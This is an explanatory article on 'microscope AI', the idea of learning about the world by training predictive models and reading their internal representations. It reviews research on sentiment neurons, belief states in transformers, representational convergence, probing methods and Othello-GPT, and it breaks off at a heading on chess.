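# Training models to predict data, then reading what they learned: does it yield knowledge, and at what cost?

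## What does it mean to get knowledge out of a predictor?

A predictor is a machine-learning model that learns to guess data it has not yet seen, such as the next word of a text or the next reading of a sensor. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, start out as predictors. To guess well, a model may have to encode a lot about whatever produced its data. Some researchers have therefore proposed microscope AI, in which people train a predictor on data they want to understand, then use tools to look inside it and learn from what it has encoded. People would still make any decisions themselves. The value of this approach depends on whether predictive training leaves anything in the model worth reading, and on how much effort it takes to read it.

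### A small predictor

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It turns an input into an output by way of many adjustable numbers, its parameters. In predictive training a computer adjusts the parameters, over and over, so that the model gives higher probability to whatever actually came next in the data. For a sequence of T items, the usual quantity to push down is the average surprise

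$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to the item that did come next. A model that was always certain and always right would score zero.

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes a predictor small enough to follow from start to finish. The three OpenAI researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict each byte of text (about one character of English) from the ones before it. They gave it no labels showing which reviews were favourable. One pass through the data, about 38 billion bytes, took about a month on four graphics processors. By the end the network scored 1.12 bits per byte, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.46 for the correct next byte. A blind guess among the 256 possible values would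 give it a probability of 0.004.

As this network processes a review, it keeps a set of 4,096 numbers, one from each unit, or neuron. It updates them after every byte, and they hold whatever it retains about the text so far. These numbers are activations, the values a network computes internally while processing an input. They change with every input, unlike parameters, which are fixed once training ends. A representation is the way a network encodes some property of its input in its activations, and Radford and colleagues found a surprisingly simple one for sentiment. They fitted a basic classifier to the 4,096 numbers, using reviews that people had already labelled as positive or negative, and added a penalty that favours classifiers that use few of the numbers. The resulting classifier relied almost entirely on one neuron. On film reviews from the website IMDB, a cut-off on that neuron's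 value alone separated positive from negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for the full set of 4,096. The neuron also affects the text the network generates. Holding it at its positive extreme during generation produced lines like "Best hammock ever!", while holding it at its negative extreme produced mostly complaints.

Such a neuron is an example of a feature, a pattern in the activations that represents one property. A feature is often a direction across many neurons rather than a single neuron. The penalised classifier served as a transparency tool (often called an interpretability tool), which is any method for finding out what a network represents or how it computes.

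On Yelp's reviews of businesses, the network's accuracy rose by little more than 1% as the labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold. Radford and colleagues suspect that the network hadn't encoded things like hospitality or location because doing so didn't help it predict product reviews. People had already sorted reviews into positive and negative, so the researchers had a named property to look for in the neurons. They had no names for what the other 4,095 neurons represented. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in 2025 that people can see every parameter and every activation in a network: "We just don't know what any of it means."

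### The output and the inside

People normally use a predictor for its output. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who has worked at Google Brain and OpenAI, likes to explain the alternative with Google Translate, according to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2019). A user types in a sentence and sees only the translation, not the great deal of linguistic knowledge the system uses to produce it, which training has left implicit in its parameters. Olah's alternative is an interface that would give people access to that knowledge.

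Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues at Google (2019) gave a small example of such an interface in *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*. They studied the internal activations of a translation model, a predictor that guesses the words of a translation given the original. The model had learned from more than 25 billion sentence pairs, each matching English with one of 102 other languages. The researchers fed it about 3,000 sentences that had the same meaning in every language, recorded the activations at each layer (one stage of the computation), and averaged them over each sentence. Then, for each pair of languages, they measured how strongly the two sets of activations correlated after a linear transformation had aligned them as closely as possible.

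The languages clustered by family, and within families by branch. Turkish and Azeri sat together, apart from Uzbek, Kyrgyz and Kazakh. Serbian and Croatian were each other's nearest neighbours, although in this data Serbian is in Cyrillic script and Croatian in Roman, and the two share no word fragments in the model's vocabulary. The result is convincing because the model was never given a family tree, yet its clusters match the one linguists had built over centuries. Because linguists already had that tree, the result taught them little. Kudugunta and colleagues warn that languages that share a script may also belong to the same political bloc, which influences what text is on the web. Some of the clustering could therefore come from the web crawl rather than the languages.

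A translation model's output is at least what the user wanted, but in other cases the output may leave out what the user wants to know, even if the model represents it internally. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses an older example in which a model predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief steals a diamond from the vault and puts a screen in front of the camera so that the picture stays the same, the predicted picture gives no clue to the theft. The model's internal states might, because anything near the camera could affect later frames, and tracking it would help the model predict them. For a language model, the "camera" is the procedure that collected its training text, from what people put on the internet to what the scraper and filters kept. The model's output is a guess at more such text, and it may not show the state of the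 world behind the text even if the model also encodes that.

Hubinger and colleagues argue for the world-model view of language models, but they don't treat it as settled. They list other things a language model might be, including a loose collection of rules of thumb. By then their interest had moved to what people can safely do with a predictor when nobody can read its internals.

### From telescope to microscope

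Olah's *Visualizing Representations* (2015) outlined the idea. Each layer of a network holds a reworked version of the data, with hundreds of dimensions or more. Olah flattened these versions into two-dimensional maps that keep similar items close together. One mapped English Wikipedia, using a network trained to predict which words occur in a paragraph. Sport took up a surprisingly large area, which Olah explained by noting that individual athletes, teams, stadiums and seasons tend to get their own articles. In his view, "understanding your model has to imply understanding the data it works on". He compared the network to a telescope, which teaches an observer something about the instrument but is remarkable for what it shows about the stars.

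The analogy doesn't quite hold here, because the stars are part of the world, whereas the size of the sport region is a fact about Wikipedia. Olah noticed this problem in a similar example. He used a network's numerical encoding of words to find a direction that runs from feminine to masculine, with words for the military and for bosses at one end and words for nurses and marriages at the other. He stressed that this reflected culture, through the way people use language, and was not intrinsic to the words.

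Two years later, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) contrasted the computer as an oracle, which answers questions so that people need not work them out, with the computer as a source of new concepts that people use in their own thinking. Its main example was a network that draws the letters of fonts. After training on more than 50,000 fonts, the network could produce a 64-by-64-pixel image of a letter, which has 4,096 values, from just 40 numbers. Averaging each of the 40 numbers across a handful of bold fonts, then subtracting the averages for some non-bold ones, gives a "bolding vector". Adding a little of this vector to any font's numbers makes the font bolder.

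The capital A's crossbar then moved down, and its strokes thickened more slowly on the inside, which kept the enclosed space open. Crude thickening would not have produced these changes. Many professional designers make them because they make the letter easier to read, but nobody had programmed the rule in. Carter and Nielsen wrote that it was "merely implicit in the model", and a person still had to notice it.

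Knowledge here should mean a true, checkable statement about the world that a person can use without the model. In the font example, "When you embolden a letter, keep its enclosed space open" qualifies, because anyone can check it against a page of bold Helvetica and a designer can follow it with a pencil. The bolding vector is useful but does not qualify, because its 40 numbers don't help someone who lacks the network. "This neuron tracks sentiment" is true and checkable, but it doesn't qualify either, because it is about a network. The requirement that the statement be about the world also rules out another of Carter and Nielsen's cases. In some models that generate faces, the vector that adds a smile also makes the face more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training pictures. The link between smiling and women is correct for those pictures but wrong as a statement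 about what a smile does to a face.

This definition allows any method of getting knowledge out of a model. Even a sentence that the model prints can be knowledge, if it is true and somebody can check it. The knowledge doesn't have to be new, though most people would presumably want it to be.

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger turned these ideas into a proposal about advanced AI. Olah suggested using machine learning as a microscope, where people train a predictor, inspect it, and use what they learn to inform their own actions. Most people who think about advanced AI instead expect developers to build agents, which are systems that take actions in the world themselves. Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with agents. He credits the term "microscope AI" to Nick Cammarata, a fellow interpretability researcher, and much of the thinking behind it to Carter and Nielsen.

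### Two steps and four costs

The version that later discussion mostly starts from is Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. It has two steps:

1. Train a predictive model on data that people want to understand, and use transparency tools to verify that the model performs no optimisation.
2. Use transparency tools to understand what the model learned about the data, and let that understanding guide human decisions.

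Optimisation in the first step means an internal search for whatever best serves some goal, which could bring back the dangers of agents. Hubinger leaves open whether anyone can cleanly separate such a search from ordinary modelling.

He then asks whether the proposal is "training competitive", meaning whether a team with a reasonable lead in AI development could work this way without losing that lead. (Whether better human understanding could do the jobs people want from advanced AI is a separate question, which he calls performance competitiveness.) For microscope AI, this depends on whether a team that learns about its data by way of a predictor can keep up with teams that work differently. Models such as GPT-2 had done well enough by then that Hubinger expected the training itself to be competitive. He thought it remained to be seen how competitive it would be to extract what those predictors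 had learned, and that this would probably depend heavily on the state of the art in transparency tools.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Without training for any particular task, it could write coherent paragraphs and, in a rudimentary way, translate and answer questions. This gave some support to the optimism about training. But Hubinger's proposal needs predictors "with useful internal representations", and GPT-2's success was in its output. OpenAI reported that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Fluent text is some evidence of a decent internal model of the world, but in 2020 it was rather weak evidence. The proposal also plainly admitted that nobody knew how to extract a predictor's knowledge.

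Hubinger treats extraction as a single cost. Splitting it up makes it easier to see where the money and effort go, and the split used from here on is this reference's own:

**total cost = training + recovery + interpretation + validation**

| Part | What it pays for | In the font example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Making the predictor | Fitting a network to 50,000 fonts |
| Recovery | Finding where and how the model encodes something | Subtracting one average from another |
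| Interpretation | Stating in human terms what the recovered thing stands for | Noticing that the A keeps its enclosed space open, and putting that into words |
| Validation | Checking against the world, not the model, that the statement is true | Looking at professionally designed fonts |

The four parts use different resources (processor time, researchers' hours, sometimes laboratory work), so the total is better given as a list than as a single number. The same group doesn't always supply all of them. A foundation model is a large predictor that its makers train on broad data and that others reuse for many tasks, so someone who reads an existing one doesn't have to train it. In *Glyph*, for instance, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) read clinical concepts out of existing medical foundation models without retraining them, then tested at other hospitals whether those concepts still predicted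 disease.

Those tests are validation, which Hubinger's two steps do not mention. The second step goes straight from understanding the model to guiding decisions. Validation may also be the hardest part to budget for, since it tends to be easy only when the finding is already known. Radford and colleagues could check their findings against reviews that people had already labelled, and Kudugunta and colleagues could use the linguists' family tree of languages. A new claim has no such reference, so somebody has to collect the evidence.

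## Why would learning to predict data create a representation of what produced it?

In 2020 the main evidence that predictors build useful internal representations was that their output was good. There is also a theoretical argument, which starts from the fact that predicting data well and compressing it well are the same task. That fact concerns only a model's output, so conclusions about its internal representations need further assumptions. Researchers have mostly tested these assumptions on small artificial data sources whose workings they know exactly.

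### Prediction as compression

Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same predictor, and the sender wants to transmit a text in as few bits as possible. They can use arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the part for the actual first symbol, divides that part in the same way for the second symbol, and so on. It then sends a binary number inside the final interval. The receiver uses the predictor to repeat the divisions and recover the text.

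The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to the symbols that occurred. Specifying a number inside an interval of width w takes about −log₂ w bits, so the length of the code is almost exactly the total surprise that predictive training pushes down. Its average over the true distribution q of the data is the cross-entropy

$$H(q, p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right],$$

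which is smallest when the predictor's probabilities p equal the true ones. Take a source that emits 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, independently each time. A predictor that gives each symbol a probability of 0.5 needs 1,000 bits for 1,000 symbols. One that gives 1 a probability of 0.7 needs about 637 on average, and one that gives it the correct 0.9 needs about 469. No code does better on average.

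Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tried this with existing language models in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. The specialised formats PNG (for images) and FLAC (for audio) compressed them to 58.5% and 30.3%. Chinchilla's figures exclude the size of the model itself, which the receiver also needs. Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but including its 14 gigabytes of parameters brought the total to 1,409%. A model with only 3.2 million parameters reached 17.7% with its parameters included, but it was trained only on Wikipedia and more than doubled the size of the photographs.

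*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) proves that prediction and compression are equivalent, up to an additive constant. A near-optimal compressor can be turned into an accurate next-word predictor, and vice versa. The proof covers only the probabilities a program produces, not how it computes them. Delétang and colleagues also turned gzip, a file compressor that exploits repeated strings, into a predictor, but inspecting gzip would presumably teach us nothing about the subject of a text.

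A predictor can approach the shortest possible code only by using the regularities in the data. If those regularities depend on something about the source that the data do not show directly, the predictor has to keep track of it to compress the data well.

### Tracking a hidden state

Consider a source with two states, A and B. In state A it emits 1 with probability 0.9, and in state B with probability 0.2. After each symbol it switches state with probability 0.1. An observer sees only the symbols. Let b be the probability, given everything so far, that the source will be in state A for the next symbol. The best possible prediction is then

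$$P(\text{next symbol is } 1) = 0.9\,b + 0.2\,(1-b) = 0.2 + 0.7\,b.$$

When the symbol arrives, Bayes' rule moves b towards the state that makes this symbol more likely. The chance of a switch then pulls it part of the way back to one half:

$$b' = 0.1 + 0.8 \cdot \frac{0.9\,b}{0.2+0.7\,b} \ \text{ after a 1}, \qquad b' = 0.1 + 0.8 \cdot \frac{0.1\,b}{0.8-0.7\,b} \ \text{ after a 0}.$$

| Symbols so far | Probability of A at the next step | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
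|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 1, 1 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

An optimal predictor must compute something equivalent to b, even though the data never show which state the source is in. Each value of b gives a different prediction, so the predictor's output determines b. Symbol counts are not enough to make these predictions, because 0, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 0 have the same counts, but the probability that the next symbol is 1 is 0.73 after the first and 0.50 after the second. The last symbol isn't enough either, because 0, 0, 0 also ends in 0, like 1, 1, 0, but the probability after it is 0.28.

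Tracking b also shortens the code. A predictor that ignores the past always gives 1 a probability of 0.55 and needs about 0.99 bits per symbol. A predictor that could see the state would need about 0.60. The best predictor that sees only the symbols needs an amount between the two, so training that reduces the loss favours tracking b.

Researchers call b a belief, though it is only a number. More generally, a belief state is a summary of the past that is as good as the whole past for predicting the future. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines it by the condition that, for any quantity f that depends on future symbols,

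$$\mathbb{E}[f(\text{future}) \mid \text{belief}] = \mathbb{E}[f(\text{future}) \mid \text{entire past}].$$

A model trained only to predict the next symbol needs to keep information about the whole future, because two histories can give the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for later ones. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a source that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees 0, 1 knows that the random bit comes next. One who sees 1, 0 can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. Both should give the next symbol a 50% chance of being 1. If it is a 1, the first observer can be sure that a 0 follows, while the second should expect a random bit. A predictor that treated the two cases as the same would therefore predict the symbol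 after that less accurately than it could have.

This reasoning is strongest for recurrent networks, such as the review predictor of Radford and colleagues, which carry everything they retain about the past in a fixed set of numbers. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, can access earlier symbols at every step, and Shai and colleagues consider it much less obvious that the reasoning applies to them. A model could also memorise the right prediction for every history. Ten binary symbols have 1,024 possible histories, but the number doubles with each further symbol, so memorising them all soon becomes impossible.

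Infinitely many different hidden-state sources can produce exactly the same data, so no model can identify the actual source from the data alone. Shai and colleagues expect a predictor to recover at most a minimal source that would produce such data, which need not be the actual one.

### Belief states inside transformers

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sources for which they could calculate the correct belief after every input. The main one, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits A, B or C. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The state it lands in emits its own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.075.

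A belief about three states consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Each new letter x moves the point according to

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where η is the row of three probabilities, and row i, column j of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. The denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. Plotting every belief that an optimal observer could reach gives a fractal, an intricate figure that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales.

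The researchers ran every possible input through a four-layer transformer and recorded its 64 activations at each position after the last layer. They fitted a linear map from those 64 numbers to the three correct probabilities, and the points it produced formed the predicted fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the correct probabilities among the inputs, so that the targets still formed the fractal but no longer matched their inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

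In Mess3, similar beliefs go with similar next-letter predictions, so the fractal could largely reflect the network's output. To separate beliefs from predictions, the researchers used a second source, which repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a bit that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An optimal observer can reach 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. The transformer still represented these beliefs differently. The correct beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between its belief representations, compared with 31% for the next-bit predictions. The geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all the layers.

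Predictions are linear in the belief, as in the formula 0.2 + 0.7b, which partly explains why a linear map succeeds. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) extends this argument to games that involve chance. But optimal prediction does not require a linear encoding. Shai and colleagues point to a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which predicts the two-random-bits source perfectly without encoding the beliefs linearly. Experiments have found that trained transformers do encode beliefs linearly, and *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same for recurrent networks.

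Reading a belief out of a model's activations does not show that training put it there. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sources with four hidden states, then fitted the same kind of linear map to untrained transformers of the same design. The map recovered the beliefs about as well from the untrained transformers as from the trained ones. A map from just the last four symbols did as well or better, which suggests that much of the information was available in the recent input without any learning.

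The evidence is stronger for Mess3, where the match improves with training. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had. Prediction error and the error in the beliefs both kept falling, roughly as power laws. But in one run that was ten times longer still, the belief error eventually rose again and began to level off. A transformer of finite size can't represent the exact beliefs, so the network may be converging to a nearby representation that it can compute.

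*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) tested whether the original Mess3 network uses the beliefs, by shifting its activations to change the encoded belief and checking whether its predictions changed as they should. With directions from ordinary regression, the method Shai and colleagues had used, the predictions barely moved. Those directions allowed near-perfect decoding, but the activations hardly varied along them. Regression with a penalty on large weights decoded the beliefs somewhat less accurately, yet shifting the activations along its directions changed the predictions almost exactly as the theory requires, with an average squared error of 0.002, against 0.214 for ordinary regression. So the network seems to use something very close to the belief, but the original method had picked out the wrong directions.

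All of this concerns sources with only a few states. The beliefs needed for natural language would have far more dimensions than a model has activations, so a model would have to compress them. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found one way this can happen. They ran five sources with three hidden states each in parallel and combined their outputs into a single symbol out of 432, with nothing to indicate that the symbol had parts. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each source separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. The number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations fell from about 100 before training to 11 by the end.

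The researchers then added noise that linked the beliefs about the five sources, so that tracking each source separately lost information. The networks still went through a phase in which they used about ten dimensions, and only later used more. This tendency to represent things as small, separate parts should make large models easier to interpret. It also means that a network may represent a source as a set of independent parts even when those parts depend on each other.

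There is little direct evidence from real language models so far. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search through a large pretrained model for the triangle-like shapes that beliefs should form, using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few features. Only one cluster of features had support from both a prediction test and a causal intervention for reading its shape as a belief.

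### How much structure can a limited observer learn?

The theory of belief states describes an optimal predictor and sets no limit on how much it can calculate. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Their measure of this, epiplexity, comes from a code that charges for the model as well as the data, like the figure of 1,409% for Llama 2. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, it takes the one that minimises the total

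$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the expected length of the data X once the receiver has the program. For this best program, the first term is the epiplexity of the data. The second is their time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to an observer with that much time.

Fair coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program predicts them as well as anything can. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator also has almost none, because no observer with a realistic time limit can find the pattern, even though a short program produced it.

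Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much information they absorb. Their simpler estimate, which they call crude, is the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss. If the loss fell in a straight line from 5 to 3 bits per symbol over a million symbols and then stayed flat, the estimate would be a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. A more rigorous method trains a second network on data that the first one generates. It typically gives values several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order by how much structure they have.

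One experiment used cellular automata, rows of on-or-off cells in which each cell changes according to its own state and that of its two neighbours. Language models had to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, the loss fell quickly and little remained to learn. Under rule 30, the models made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly and learned far more structure than under the other two rules. The three rules are equally short, so the length of the program that produced the data is a poor predictor of how much a model will learn from it.

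A predictor may even need more than the program that generated its data, because it sometimes has to work backwards. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about predicting the murderer's name in a murder mystery. The author may have chosen the murderer first and written the clues to fit, but the model has to infer the name from the clues. In a simple version, the researchers generated sequences from tables of transition probabilities between eight symbols, and gave the model each table with part of it missing. The model learned to use the visible part and to estimate the rest from the sequence so far, though the program that generated the sequences does no such estimating.

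Limited computing power can also lead a model to learn regularities at a higher level than the mechanism. Rule 54 produces shapes that travel along the row and collide, and a model that can't apply the rule 48 times has to learn about these shapes instead. When the researchers let models work through the intermediate steps and gave them enough computing power, the code suddenly became much shorter and the epiplexity dropped, probably because the models had found the simple rule. A researcher who looked inside the weaker model might therefore find facts about travelling shapes rather than the rule. Those facts could still be knowledge in the sense used here, and someone who also can't run the full simulation might find them more useful than the rule.

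The order of the data also affects how much structure a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in which either the moves or the final position came first. Models that saw the final position first had to infer how the game had reached it, and they absorbed more structure. After further training, they were about as good at chess puzzles as the other models and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. In the images, over 99% of the information was unpredictable detail such as exact pixel values. Epiplexity measures only the amount of structure, though, and a model can absorb a lot of structure that is irrelevant to what people want to know.

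### Do different models converge?

If training pushes models towards a representation of what produced their data, then models that learn about the same world in different ways should become more alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that this is happening, and that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows that real objects cast on a cave wall. In the paper's analogy, images and texts are different shadows of the same reality.

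Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. For each item, they listed the other items with the most similar activations in each model, then scored each pair of models from 0 to 1 by the average overlap between their lists. Better language models scored higher with vision models, and among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were also more alike. But the highest score between a language model and a vision model was only about 0.16, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

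They offer three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a version of the hypothesis for an idealised world. It applies to contrastive learning, in which a model learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. An ideal model of this kind arranges its representations f so that, up to a constant,

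$$\langle f(a), f(b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

The left side measures how similar the representations of a and b are. The right side measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If every observation corresponds to exactly one event in the world, these rates are the same for pictures, words and the events themselves, so every ideal model learns the same similarities.

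Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real observations don't meet that condition. A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and a photograph can't easily show a belief in free speech. Consistent with this, more detailed captions raised the scores. The proof also doesn't cover models that learn by predicting words, but Huh and colleagues found that both a language model trained to fill in missing words and a contrastive one arrange colours roughly as people perceive them.

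The main dispute since then has been about measurement. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that similarity scores can rise with model size, and with the number of layers compared, even when the representations are no more similar. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend with model size then largely disappeared for measures that compare the overall arrangement of items, but remained for measures based on nearest neighbours. Larger models were more alike in which items they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove the trend in overall arrangement if it is applied to the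 best match among many layers. They consider convergence of the overall arrangement an open question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a result more damaging to the case for convergence. Across language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, untrained models were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 and 0.612 on centred kernel alignment. The similarity that remained after training was mostly in how the models process their input rather than in how they reason. Centred kernel alignment is one of the measures that changed most under the correction by Gröger and colleagues, so the exact gap may be unreliable. The result is still a reason to check any claim of convergence against untrained models, as with the beliefs in small transformers.

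*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity alone can't show this, because without some criterion for what a representation is about, models might share spurious correlations rather than a picture of reality. This risk is particularly high for models that learn from the same data. Two networks trained on the face pictures that Carter and Nielsen discussed, where more women than men were smiling, could have perfectly matching representations in which a smile makes a face more feminine.

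## What have language models been shown to represent?

To find out what a model represents, researchers have to choose a property, such as the contents of a square on a game board or the latitude of a city, and test whether the model's activations encode it. The standard tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict that property from the activations. The classifier that picked out a single sentiment neuron was a probe, and so were the linear maps that recovered belief states.

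### How a probe works

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the world inside Llama 2, using versions with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They had the names and coordinates of 39,585 places, from Los Angeles to the Caspian Sea. They fed each name to the model and saved the activations at its last token (a word or piece of a word), layer by layer. For one layer this gives a table A, with a row for each place and a column for each of several thousand activations. A linear probe is a set of weights W that turns each row into a guess at the true latitude and longitude, Y. Gurnee and Tegmark chose the weights by

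$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W}\; \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2.$$

The first term is the squared error of the guesses. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual places. They fitted the probe on some of the places and tested it on the rest. The score, R², is the share of the variation in the true coordinates that the guesses account for, so 1 means the guesses are perfect and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average. The probe on the largest model scored 0.91.

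A probe's high score doesn't prove that the model contains a map, because the probe might have learned the task itself from the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes also training the same kind of probe on a meaningless control task. If the real task is to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, the control task gives every word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. The model's training would not have led it to encode these random labels, so the probe has to learn them itself. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes were more selective than nonlinear probes of similar accuracy.

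Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need a baseline but object to the control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so a probe can get the best possible score just by memorising words. A good control should resemble the real task more closely, as one does in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). The probes in that paper predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning will help when researchers copy them into a run where the model answers directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by using position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes trained on the real labels still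 beat their controls.

An untrained network provides another baseline, as it did for belief states. Neither comparison shows that the model uses the information the probe decodes. Showing that requires intervening on the activations, as Emneby and colleagues did to change the encoded beliefs.

### A board that the model never saw

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tried all of this on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. They trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was given to the model as a single symbol, with a different symbol for each of the 60 squares where a player can move. The input didn't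 indicate that the squares form a grid or that the discs have colours.

The model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this. The researchers trained another copy on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the 27% or so for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with about 25% for an untrained network. That gap is encouraging, but a nonlinear probe can do some computation itself. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the probe, rather than the model, may have worked out the board.

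The interventions are better evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, then compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They counted each illegal move the model predicted and each legal move it missed as an error. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per case from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Such boards can't have appeared in training, so the model was probably combining the contents of individual squares.

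Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the encoding was simpler than it had looked. Linear probes classified discs with 99.6% accuracy when the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, compared with 75% when the labels were "black" and "white". A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a probe for black has to reverse its reading every turn, which a linear probe can't do. The relative encoding suits the task because it makes the rule for a legal move the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, which left 0.10 errors per case, compared with 2.72 without the intervention.

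Li and colleagues chose the right property and described it in almost the right terms, but still concluded that the representation was nonlinear "in an essential way". So a probe may fail simply because the researchers used the wrong categories.

Othello-GPT's representation of the board also doesn't explain everything the model does. Towards the end of a game, the legal moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the full board could. This is consistent with the model being partly a collection of local rules, like those that *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for in single neurons.

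The basic result also holds in other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes models that learned several versions of the rules at once. Editing a model's representation of the board in a variant worked about as well with probe directions from the standard game as with the variant's own, so the models seem to reuse much of one board representation for different games.

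### Chess, and the strength of the players

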